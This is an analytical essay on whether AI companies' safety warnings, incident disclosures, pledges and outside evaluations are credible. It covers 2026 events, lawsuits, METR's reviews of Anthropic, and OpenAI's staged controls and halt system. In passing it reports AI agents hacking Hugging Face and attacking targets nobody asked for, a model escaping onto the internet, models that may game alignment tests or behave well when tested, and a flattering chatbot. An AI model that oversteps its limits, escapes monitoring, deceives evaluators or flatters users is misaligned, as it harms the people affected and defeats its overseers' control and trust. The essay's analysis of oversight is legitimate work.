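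On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

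Amodei proposed slowing down rather than stopping training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators immediately, but not to slowing down alone. The slowdown depended on agreement among companies and then among governments.

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time that day, and an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns an AI laboratory, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. Altman had told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

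The three endorsements required less sacrifice than the essay. Amodei had already taken the risk of speaking first, and a chief executive who agrees that everyone should slow down gives rivals no advantage. Altman made a sacrifice by postponing the share sale, if safety was his reason, but the delay might also have suited his company, which was losing ground to Anthropic.

Late that night David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, which would be a costly signal. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend the rules in their own favor.

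On Monday the S&P 500 fell 0.48% and the Nasdaq 0.56%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) reports that Nvidia was down more than 3% that morning and an index of chipmakers almost 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. The analyst Gil Luria attributed the split to the big technology companies' ability to stop building data centers if progress slowed and profit from those they had. Chipmakers' sales depend on that construction.

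This fall does not show what the warnings cost the developers. It was small, and investors were also worried about oil prices, inflation and an expected rise in interest rates. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so shareholders in other companies bore most of the loss. Luria also doubted that a slowdown was coming, because the laboratories had not announced any halt to training.

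The two governments that mattered most rejected the idea. Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the warnings fearmongering. By Tuesday, distrust of the companies had ended any hope of quick action, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026).

### The case for disbelief

Sceptics start from the claim that warnings advertise power. Newport, a computer scientist, calls the practice "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*, his response to *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic report on self-improving AI. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed.

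Newport finds the idea absurd, and signalling theory explains why. Nobody would pay more for a truck because it might catch fire, so the announcement would ruin Ford, and people would believe it because it was so damaging. But an AI system that could escape human control would also have to be extremely capable, and many customers and investors want capable AI. An AI company can therefore profit from the kind of statement that would be very expensive for a carmaker.

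Newport also argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money. This leaves out Amodei's position that a careful company does more good by taking part, because refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian governments. That position may be wrong, and it is very convenient for someone who runs an AI company, but a sincere person could hold it. One reader of Newport's post objects that fossil fuel companies also knew of grave risks and went to great lengths to hide them. Another replies that AI companies publicize the risks for the same purpose, to raise the value of their shares.

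The second premise is that the rules the companies ask for would protect the leaders. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown negotiated by the top laboratories could preserve their lead. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* adds that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. For example, if testing rules cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half.

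A pause could also help the leading developers by heading off harsher laws, letting them recover what they have spent on existing models, and giving them a respectable excuse if progress was slowing anyway. According to 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, Sacks said in an interview that Anthropic and OpenAI had become a duopoly and should not ask for relief from antitrust law or legal liability in return for making their products safe. Amodei had indeed written that some forms of coordination raised legal difficulties and would need the government's support.

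Some of the people who make this argument have an interest in it, since investors in smaller AI companies would lose from rules that favored large ones. Joe Lonsdale is more persuasive because he has invested in Anthropic. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports his warning that the regulations Anthropic and OpenAI support could create an oligopoly. If he is right, he was arguing against rules that would raise the value of his Anthropic shares, though he may also have stakes in companies that the rules would burden.

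The third premise concerns timing. In mid-September Anthropic was about to file for a share sale. Olson reports that it hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. At that valuation, a warning that raised investors' estimate of the company's value by 1% would add $20 billion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that he "is not worried enough to delay going public."

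A company preparing to sell shares also has a legal reason to talk about danger. American securities law requires it to tell investors about important risks, and a company that has done so is harder to sue if one of them happens. We would therefore expect any well-advised company in Anthropic's position to be somewhat frank about risk.

If all three premises are true, an insincere company would also have issued the warning. The warning is then weak evidence of sincerity, but it isn't evidence of insincerity. In the earlier example with many impostors, the display raised belief in a sender's sincerity only from 30% to about 36%. Sacks goes further and treats the warnings as a ploy. To support that, he would need to show that an insincere company was more likely to speak out than a sincere one.

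The words alone are little evidence of sincerity. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says but does not believe the same of Altman or Musk, although all three had just said nearly the same thing. His opinion must come from what he already knew about them.

### What speaking out can cost

Defenders of the companies reply that warnings invite regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. A company that persuades the public that AI is dangerous can't control how the public responds. Amodei wants rules that would let his company keep building, and he proposes some in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But his warnings also help Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

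This reply is weakened by the fact that the companies already faced possible regulation when they spoke. Berkowitz notes that the midterm elections were 51 days away, that legislators had begun to think cracking down on AI would win votes, and that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. If strict laws were likely anyway, a warning added little to the risk and gave the companies some influence over the content of those laws.

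The effect on customers is harder to judge. A bank might hesitate to rely on a company whose chief executive talks about rogue agents taking over the internet, or it might trust that company more than a rival that never mentions the problem. Some American businesses use Chinese models, but Olson attributes this to lower prices and fear of competition from the leading laboratories, not to those laboratories' warnings.

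Whether a slowdown would help the leading developers also depends on who slows down. The analyst Dan Ives argued on the Monday of the market fall that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. A slowdown preserves the leaders' advantage only if it also binds their competitors. The sceptics' second premise therefore fits Amodei's call for coordination much better than it would fit a decision by Anthropic to slow down alone.

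The defenders' best point is that a statement can be both sincere and profitable. Olson quotes the technology investor Gavin Baker, who said that Amodei was surely sincere, even though his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". A dentist who recommends a filling earns money from it, but the tooth may still need one. Because a dishonest dentist would give the same advice, the patient has to look at the X-ray or ask someone else.

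What a speaker said before he could profit from a warning helps show whether it is sincere. Amodei writes that he was working on the risks of AI in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, which is decent evidence that his concern is real. The evidence is weaker for his views on slowing down. He says that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. That is plausible, but he also changed his mind when, by Karpf's account, his company was winning the race.

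The costs and benefits can be put together as follows. Let A be what a developer gains by warning the public, in attention, investment and favorable rules. Let L be what it loses to regulators, courts and nervous customers. An insincere developer issues the warning if A is greater than L. A sincere one also puts some value, V, on the chance that its warning will make the whole industry more careful, so it speaks if A + V is greater than L. The warning separates the two only when

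A < L < A + V.

Suppose A is $300 million and V is $400 million. If L is $200 million, both developers speak and the public can't tell which is sincere. If L rises to $500 million, the insincere developer would lose $200 million by speaking and the sincere one would gain $200 million, so only the sincere one speaks. If L rises to $800 million, neither speaks. Raising the cost of warnings can therefore make them more believable, but too high a cost silences sincere developers as well.

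### Executives' words in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair competition and cite documented cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements about the danger.

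Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) describes two public warnings. In 2015 Altman said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2025 Amodei said there was about a 25% chance that the future of AI would go "really, really badly". No court had ruled on the nonprofits' complaint when Bot Mutiny published its summary.

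The suit shows that a warning can become costly long after the speaker gives it, even if the suit is unlikely to succeed. If an order to stop development would halve the value of a $2 trillion company, a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an order is an expected loss of $1 billion.

However, as with Anthropic's delay of Claude, a warning's credibility depends on the cost the speaker expected. Altman can hardly have foreseen in 2015 that a court would read his remark eleven years later, so the lawsuit adds no evidence about how sincere he was then. An executive who issues the same warning today knows that plaintiffs may quote it, so today's warning is slightly better evidence of sincerity.

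It is also unclear how much the warnings added to the companies' legal trouble. The nonprofits sued Meta too, although it was not one of the four laboratories that endorsed the slowdown in September. They might have sued all five companies over the cyberattacks alone.

A different lawsuit is better evidence that the September statements put the companies at legal risk. According to Bot Mutiny, CBS News reported a suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of making an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Those are the four laboratories whose leaders spoke out on 12 September, and Meta is not named in the suit. Speaking out seems to have exposed them to a claim that a silent company avoided. But the claim doesn't help anyone tell a sincere speaker from an insincere one, since all four face it.

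Some lawsuits come closer to separating them. The plaintiff in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) argues that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous, and quotes a warning from the company's own senior safety researchers that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The complaint also alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into one week. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs makes a similar argument in its own case, accusing OpenAI of pursuing its fortune "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT".

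In these cases, knowing about a danger makes careless behavior look worse. A company that warned of a risk can point to any serious precautions it then took, but if it carried on as before, its warning is evidence against it. If courts accept this reasoning, L will be larger for a developer that doesn't act on its own warnings, and a warning will work a little like a pledge. But the nonprofits' suit would not have this effect, because they are asking the judge to stop careful developers as well as careless ones.

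Public Citizen, one of the four nonprofits, had earlier criticized a letter in which dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, said there was a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks using AI. Its *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accused the companies of fighting to weaken or block safeguards at the same time. A group can consistently call a warning hypocritical and then use it in court, because a plaintiff can show that a company knew of a danger without showing that the company cared about it.

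### Confessing to a particular failure

Confessions might seem more damaging to a developer than warnings, because they describe things that have already happened at that company. In July 2026 Anthropic published a report on incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Amodei cited it in his September essay and wrote that events similar to the Hugging Face hack, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

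How much such a confession harms a company depends on what it reveals. Admitting that a model broke the rules and hacked something is embarrassing, but it also shows customers that the model is good at hacking. Anthropic also benefited from the comparison with OpenAI, which had just had a worse accident. By contrast, OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" only made the product sound worse. That admission also became evidence in the Lines complaint. Even so, it doesn't prove much about OpenAI's honesty, because users had already complained about the flattery.

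In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a simple account of when people will reveal bad news. Suppose each developer's year has a score from 0 (no safety problems) to 10 (terrible), all scores are equally likely, and a developer can prove its score but can't forge one. If every developer stays silent, outsiders assume an average score of 5, so any developer below 5 does better by publishing its score. Those still silent then average 7.5, which gives any developer below 7.5 a reason to publish. This continues until only the worst developer gains nothing by publishing.

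This works only if silence looks bad, which requires outsiders to know that a silent developer has something to report. Suppose half of all developers don't track their incidents and so have no score to publish. Outsiders can't tell them from developers that are hiding a bad score. The process then stops when outsiders assume that a silent developer has a score of about 5.9, and the 41% of record-keeping developers with worse scores stay silent. If only 10% of developers keep no records, the assumed score worsens to 7.6, and 24% of the record-keepers stay silent. A developer that expects a bad score also has a reason not to track its incidents.

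The other condition is that the developer must not be able to choose what its report leaves out. In the example, each developer publishes a single score that covers everything. A real developer that has had three incidents can publish only two of them, and its report will look the same as one from a developer that had two.

The public version of the August 2026 risk report linked in Amodei's essay is partly redacted. A Reuters story of 4 September, linked by EconoTimes, described the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI agents as a previously undisclosed incident. OpenAI had by then already discussed the Hugging Face hack at length. Developers can have good reasons to withhold details, such as protecting a victim or keeping a hacking method secret. But an outsider who reads a frank account of one incident can't conclude that it was the only one, or the worst.

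The Hugging Face hack itself was harder to hide, because the victim was another company and could have described the attack whatever OpenAI chose to say. OpenAI's confession is therefore weak evidence about its character. Reporting an incident that stayed inside a company's own test environment is better evidence of honesty if nobody else would have found out, just as the friar's private scourging was better evidence of faith. Anthropic's July report falls somewhere in between. It appeared in the same month as the hack, when people had an obvious reason to ask whether other developers had had similar accidents, and a leak would have been much more damaging than an early admission.

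When silence is very damaging, almost everyone confesses, so the public learns what happened but not who is honest. Fewer people confess when silence is safe, but their confessions are better evidence of honesty. The first situation is clearly better for preventing accidents.

Confessing can also attract investigators. Bot Mutiny relays an Axios report that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, and a Euronews report that the European Union's AI Office had requested information from both. If developers conclude that frankness leads to investigations, they will report less. Aviation addresses this problem by partly protecting people who confess. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA program can usually avoid a penalty. This protection makes their reports weaker evidence of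 good character, but it also produces more reports, which help prevent crashes.

### People who pay in person

Executives who issue warnings usually keep their jobs and shares, while employees who resign over safety give up their salaries and sometimes much more.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take the shares of former employees who had declined to sign.

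Kokotajlo expected to lose the money when he made his choice, so this reversal doesn't weaken the signal. His refusal comes close to meeting the separating condition, because a person who didn't care about the freedom to criticise OpenAI would have had little reason to risk most of his savings for it, and nobody could have been sure that refusing would bring him fame. His refusal is strong evidence that he believed what he said, but not that his predictions about AI were correct.

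Coxon's resignation is harder to interpret. Sacks suggested that it was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). The resignation helped Anthropic in one way, by drawing attention to the danger shortly before Amodei published his essay. But a researcher who says that his former company's work might kill everyone is an awkward ally for a company about to sell shares, and the timing alone doesn't show that anyone planned the resignation.

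The size of Coxon's sacrifice depends on his contract. Leaving just before a huge share sale could cost someone a fortune if he had not yet earned the right to keep his shares, and very little if he had. Observers deciding how much weight to give a resignation should ask about this first, and then about what the person does next, because a well-paid job at a competitor would make up for much of the loss.

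Many more employees have spoken out without leaving. In July 2026 over 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei later borrowed the letter's name for his essay. Signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, since the signatories kept their salaries and shares, and no company could easily punish so many people.

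The number of signatures is still informative, because engineers and researchers see things that outsiders don't, and their jobs don't usually include publicity. This makes it harder to argue that the companies' warnings are purely a marketing invention. But the signatures amount to less than 1,100 independent judgments, because colleagues influence one another. Many signatories also own shares in their employers, so some would profit from a slowdown if Sacks and Gurley are right that it would protect the leading companies.

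Signing must also have been riskier at some companies than at others. Anthropic employees were asking for something close to what their chief executive would soon request himself. At a company whose leaders opposed a slowdown, signing could have damaged an employee's career, so an outsider would learn more from it about the person who signed.

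## What would let outsiders check a safety sacrifice?

King Louis VIII exposed the hermit who claimed to be Count Baldwin by asking him a few questions that the real count could easily have answered. A good check on an AI developer would likewise be easy for an honest developer to pass and very hard for a dishonest one.

Suppose a developer announces that it has stopped training a dangerous model, and being believed is worth 100 to it. It loses 5 by letting inspectors in, and another 200 if they expose its claim as false. If inspectors catch 60% of false claims, a liar loses 125 on average (5 + 0.6 × 200), which is more than the 100 it stands to gain, so only an honest developer benefits from making the claim. The honest developer loses 5, compared with the 40 that the sincere sender had to give up in the first example of a costly display. These inspectors learn whether training has stopped,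 but not the developer's reason for stopping.

Checks can also help ensure that developers keep their pledges. A developer that cares only about money keeps a pledge if the expected loss from breaking it, p × R, is at least the gain, T. Here p is the chance of detection and R is the loss that follows detection. In the earlier example, where T rose to $1 billion, better detection alone could not make the developer keep its pledge. But if inspectors raised p from 0.5 to 0.9 and a fine raised R from $400 million to $1.2 billion, the expected loss would be $1.08 billion and the developer would keep the pledge.

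### What outsiders would need to know

The policy researcher Miles Brundage described the general problem in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the November 2024 US election. He calls a developer "benign" if it is not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should be confident that it won't cause a catastrophe by accident, help someone else cause one, or let thieves steal a model that could. Its statements about risks, safeguards and uses should be complete and accurate. It should not be planning deliberate harm, and if its plans changed, outsiders should be able to notice in time to respond.

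Outsiders can learn very little about most of this from a pause or a lost contract. Brundage thinks better evidence is hard to produce because the same AI system has both harmless and harmful uses, and because the proof may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Volkswagen fooled inspectors by cheating on emissions tests, even though cars are a much narrower technology than AI.

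But rivals have solved similar problems before. Inspectors check chemical factories for weapons production without giving away the owners' industrial secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment to find out whether they could detect underground nuclear tests. Brundage wants AI companies to try similar arrangements. For example, a neutral auditor could examine private evidence and publish only a conclusion, or a law could require all developers to disclose the same facts, so that none loses by going first.

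Brundage also proposes rewarding people who report false safety claims, as the American securities regulator already does for financial fraud. Suppose 50 employees know about a hidden breach, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 64%. If a reward raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 92%. A worldwide scheme for AI is only a proposal, and he warns that a badly designed one could encourage people to leak dangerous technology, or to create the bad behavior they then report.

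### Putting the argument in writing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models escaped onto the internet. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Safety cases for AI exist only in an early form. OpenAI called full ones an "aspirational north star", since each new level of capability makes it harder to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

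OpenAI described its procedures more fully on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's development and use into three stages, which are research, use by its own staff and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

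OpenAI's argument for safety changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation and monitoring, and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways to escape the isolation. Once staff start using the model in their work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so the argument depends much more on how the model behaves. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

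Writing the argument down makes a breach easier to detect, because a specific claim can turn out to be false, but vague claims help less. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that what companies now say about losing control of AI is too general to verify or disprove. Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack but was giving her own opinion. She adds that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to game them. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than audit companies against their own claims. If she is right, an auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its safety case and still tell the public little about the danger.

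OpenAI has also suggested that all developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of ability. The first test would be how well people can monitor a model. But ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI left open both the threshold and what a developer would have to do to pass.

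### METR's review of Anthropic

The best example of an outsider testing such an argument concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its section on misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developer did not intend) rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known kinds of misalignment. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, but listed reasons it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believed.

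*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The public version also left out some examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

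A risk that is low because the models have limited abilities will not stay low if they keep improving. To reach its August conclusion again about a stronger model, Anthropic would need better evidence about the model's aims or the safeguards around it.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much their agreement should reassure anyone. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the risk was high, and that a reviewer always reports a low risk correctly. A verdict of "low" then reduces that chance to about 5% if the reviewer misses half of high risks, or to about 2% if the reviewer misses a fifth of them.

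None of this suggests that Anthropic was insincere. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the company credit for alarming disclosures that it did not have to make, provided it left out nothing worse. In one disclosed case, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. A developer can be frank about its failures and sincerely, even correctly, believe that its models are safe, yet lack the evidence to prove it. Sacrificing time or revenue would not have given Anthropic that evidence.

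### How much access, and for whom?

The October review was, by its own description, "relatively lightweight", because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced much deeper access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk staff, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

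OpenAI has gone less far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each group will study particular questions. METR, for instance, will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but notes that they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

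Outside testing with real access therefore exists, though only by the companies' consent. The terms vary.

| Assessment | What the evaluators could see | What the company could keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic, October | The internal risk report | Anything, or the whole review; it removed nothing |
| METR on Anthropic, November | The internal report and extensive other private data | Any private information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
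| Apollo at OpenAI, over four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |

Deeper access gave METR more evidence in November, but the public saw less of the important evidence. Anthropic described its deletions from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that evidence had been removed and describe it in general terms. Readers still had to take METR's interpretation largely on trust, and METR acknowledged that much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible reading.

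That assessment did produce a result Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The refusal would then be informative, as silence is when a developer is known to have something to report.

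A developer could defeat any of these arrangements by showing evaluators a safer model than the one it uses, or by hiding a project from them. Models could also defeat them by behaving well whenever they detect a test. Long access to the developer's ordinary work helps with all three problems, because months of records are harder to fake than a single demonstration.

### Are the evaluators independent?

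*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, while Anthropic can ask METR to leave. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.

The remaining objections concern friendship and money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with some of them. It refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. It also received $10 million through a RAND Corporation program funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects, but cannot prove, that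 the donors always meant the money for METR. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's position is that it should disclose these ties and publish what it can. Cotra defends this approach by arguing that outsiders have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should not have to trust its judgement. If an evaluator sets out its evidence and methods, other scientists can tell whether it was competent or too friendly. This defense is good for the October review, from which Anthropic removed nothing, but weaker for November, when readers could not see most of the evidence that mattered.

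METR's record also suggests that it doesn't simply say what Anthropic wants. In May 2026 METR found that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The reviews in October and November were also critical, but in both METR accepted that the risk was low, so nobody knows what either side would do if METR concluded that Anthropic had to stop training. The same uncertainty applies to a pledge that a developer has kept only while doing so was easy.

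Some repairs are fairly simple. Anthropic already says that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they assess nor depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Several evaluators with different funders and friends would be harder to influence than one. Paying them from a common fund and requiring a company to give public reasons for ending their access would also help. The Italian brotherhoods that whipped themselves under Church supervision also answered to an authority they could not dismiss.

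### Halts that outsiders can confirm

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI can now end a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, using a central system called Control Room. The system works on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher building a stop button into a program. For frontier research, output also stops if Control Room fails.

The escape on 20 September shows that the ability to halt work in 35 seconds helps only once somebody decides to order the halt. OpenAI's monitoring detected the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff did not stop the work for about another two and a half hours. A kill switch failed that day, which may account for some of the delay.

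No outsider is known to have an independent way to confirm such a halt. An observer would need evidence that the run had stopped and that the developer had not continued it somewhere else. Patell and Guest identify the same two problems for countries. A rival would have to verify what the known AI systems can do and that there are no unknown ones, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country.

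Embedded evaluators could confirm the first part today if a company let them see its computing records. For the second, Brundage suggests tracking the supply of AI chips, which few companies make. Chips with built-in limits on their use could eventually both reveal and enforce a halt, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might need several more years.

OpenAI has also decided to publish how well its models predict text over time, as a common measure of progress. If every developer did this honestly, outsiders could see whether a promised slowdown had happened. But the company reports these numbers itself, and a developer could leave out its best model.

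### Deposits and the problem of great power

A developer could also hand money to a neutral party and lose it if it broke its pledge. With a deposit of D, the pledge holds when

p × (R + D) ≥ T.

If p is 0.9, R is $400 million and T is $1 billion, a deposit of about $711 million is enough. An honest developer gets the money back, but if it could have earned 6 percentage points more elsewhere, the deposit costs it about $43 million a year. A dishonest developer expects to lose most of the deposit, so the arrangement distinguishes honest developers from dishonest ones without making the honest ones suffer much. It would fail if nobody could detect a breach, or if the developer had a say in choosing the judge.

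Using escrow to back AI safety pledges is still only a theory. The idea comes from Patell and Guest, whose paper is about the United States rather than companies. They ask how a country close to building extremely powerful AI could convince its rivals that it would not use the AI to threaten their survival, since an unconvinced rival might attack first. They suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow, then recover them if it showed restraint or forfeit them if it didn't, though they admit that this is far outside normal policy.

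Their account of why reassurance is so hard begins with sunk costs. Both a restrained country and an aggressive one want to avoid being attacked while they build the technology, but the aggressive one has more to gain because it also expects to dominate everyone afterwards. Suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 100 to the restrained country and 600 to the aggressive one. The aggressive country would then make any sacrifice that the restrained one would, so no sacrifice, however large, can prove restraint.

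Another problem with tying hands is that voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country gained by it. Other governments could normally retaliate later, but a country with overwhelming power might no longer care, so the penalty could disappear just when it was needed. A deposit has the same weakness, because its value stays fixed while the gain from breaking the promise grows. In the example above, if T rose to $100 billion, the deposit would have to be about $111 billion, more than Anthropic hoped to raise from its share sale.

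The safest promise would therefore be one that a country could not break. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or reliably refuse to use them against other countries. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will refuse, and anyone with its weights can cheaply train the refusals away. The model might also help build a successor without the same limits, or invent a weapon that works without AI.

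Patell and Guest think several imperfect measures together might reassure rivals for long enough, if those rivals doubt that overwhelming power is possible or expect to catch up eventually. Regular contact also helps when leadership changes, because it keeps providing new evidence about what the current leaders want. An AI company is far weaker than the state that regulates it, so the argument applies to it less strictly. But the more a developer expects to gain from having the most powerful AI, the less a fixed penalty will restrain it, and the more important it becomes to check before it has that AI.

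### What law could add

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require some developers to publish safety frameworks, but stronger powers are still only proposals. In his November essay, Amodei called for legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, undergo outside testing and host evaluators in their laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block dangerous training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

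A legal right of access would raise p and answer the complaint that Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators. Fines would raise R. The power to block training would reduce T, because a developer gains little from breaking a rule if the government can stop the run. The waiting period would give evaluators time to act before a new model speeds up the work they are trying to assess.

The wait might not give the evaluators enough time. METR's two reviews of the models that Anthropic had in July came out 97 and 113 days after the date they covered. Part of that time passed before Anthropic published its own report, and a team already inside the company should be faster. But the rule has to specify whether the developer may go ahead if the evaluators have not finished when the wait ends.

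OpenAI also supports legislation in principle. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for common rules on transparency and accountability, and for public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. A company gives up little by making such a statement until a legislature considers a particular bill, and Bores has accused OpenAI of working against mandatory audits in several states. Supporting a specific law that would subject OpenAI to penalties would be better evidence.

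One objection to stronger checks is that they would reveal too much. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Self-interest is part of the reason, but publishing methods that help rivals build stronger models faster could also make a slowdown harder. Giving evaluators private access avoids much of the problem, but the public then has to trust the evaluators.

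Giving evaluators an employee's access also creates a security risk, because each one is another person a spy could bribe or whose account a hacker could steal. An evaluator who works with several developers could expose all of them. Evaluators don't need to take evidence away, though, and working on company hardware, as METR's team does at Anthropic, limits the risk. It also lets the company watch what they look at.

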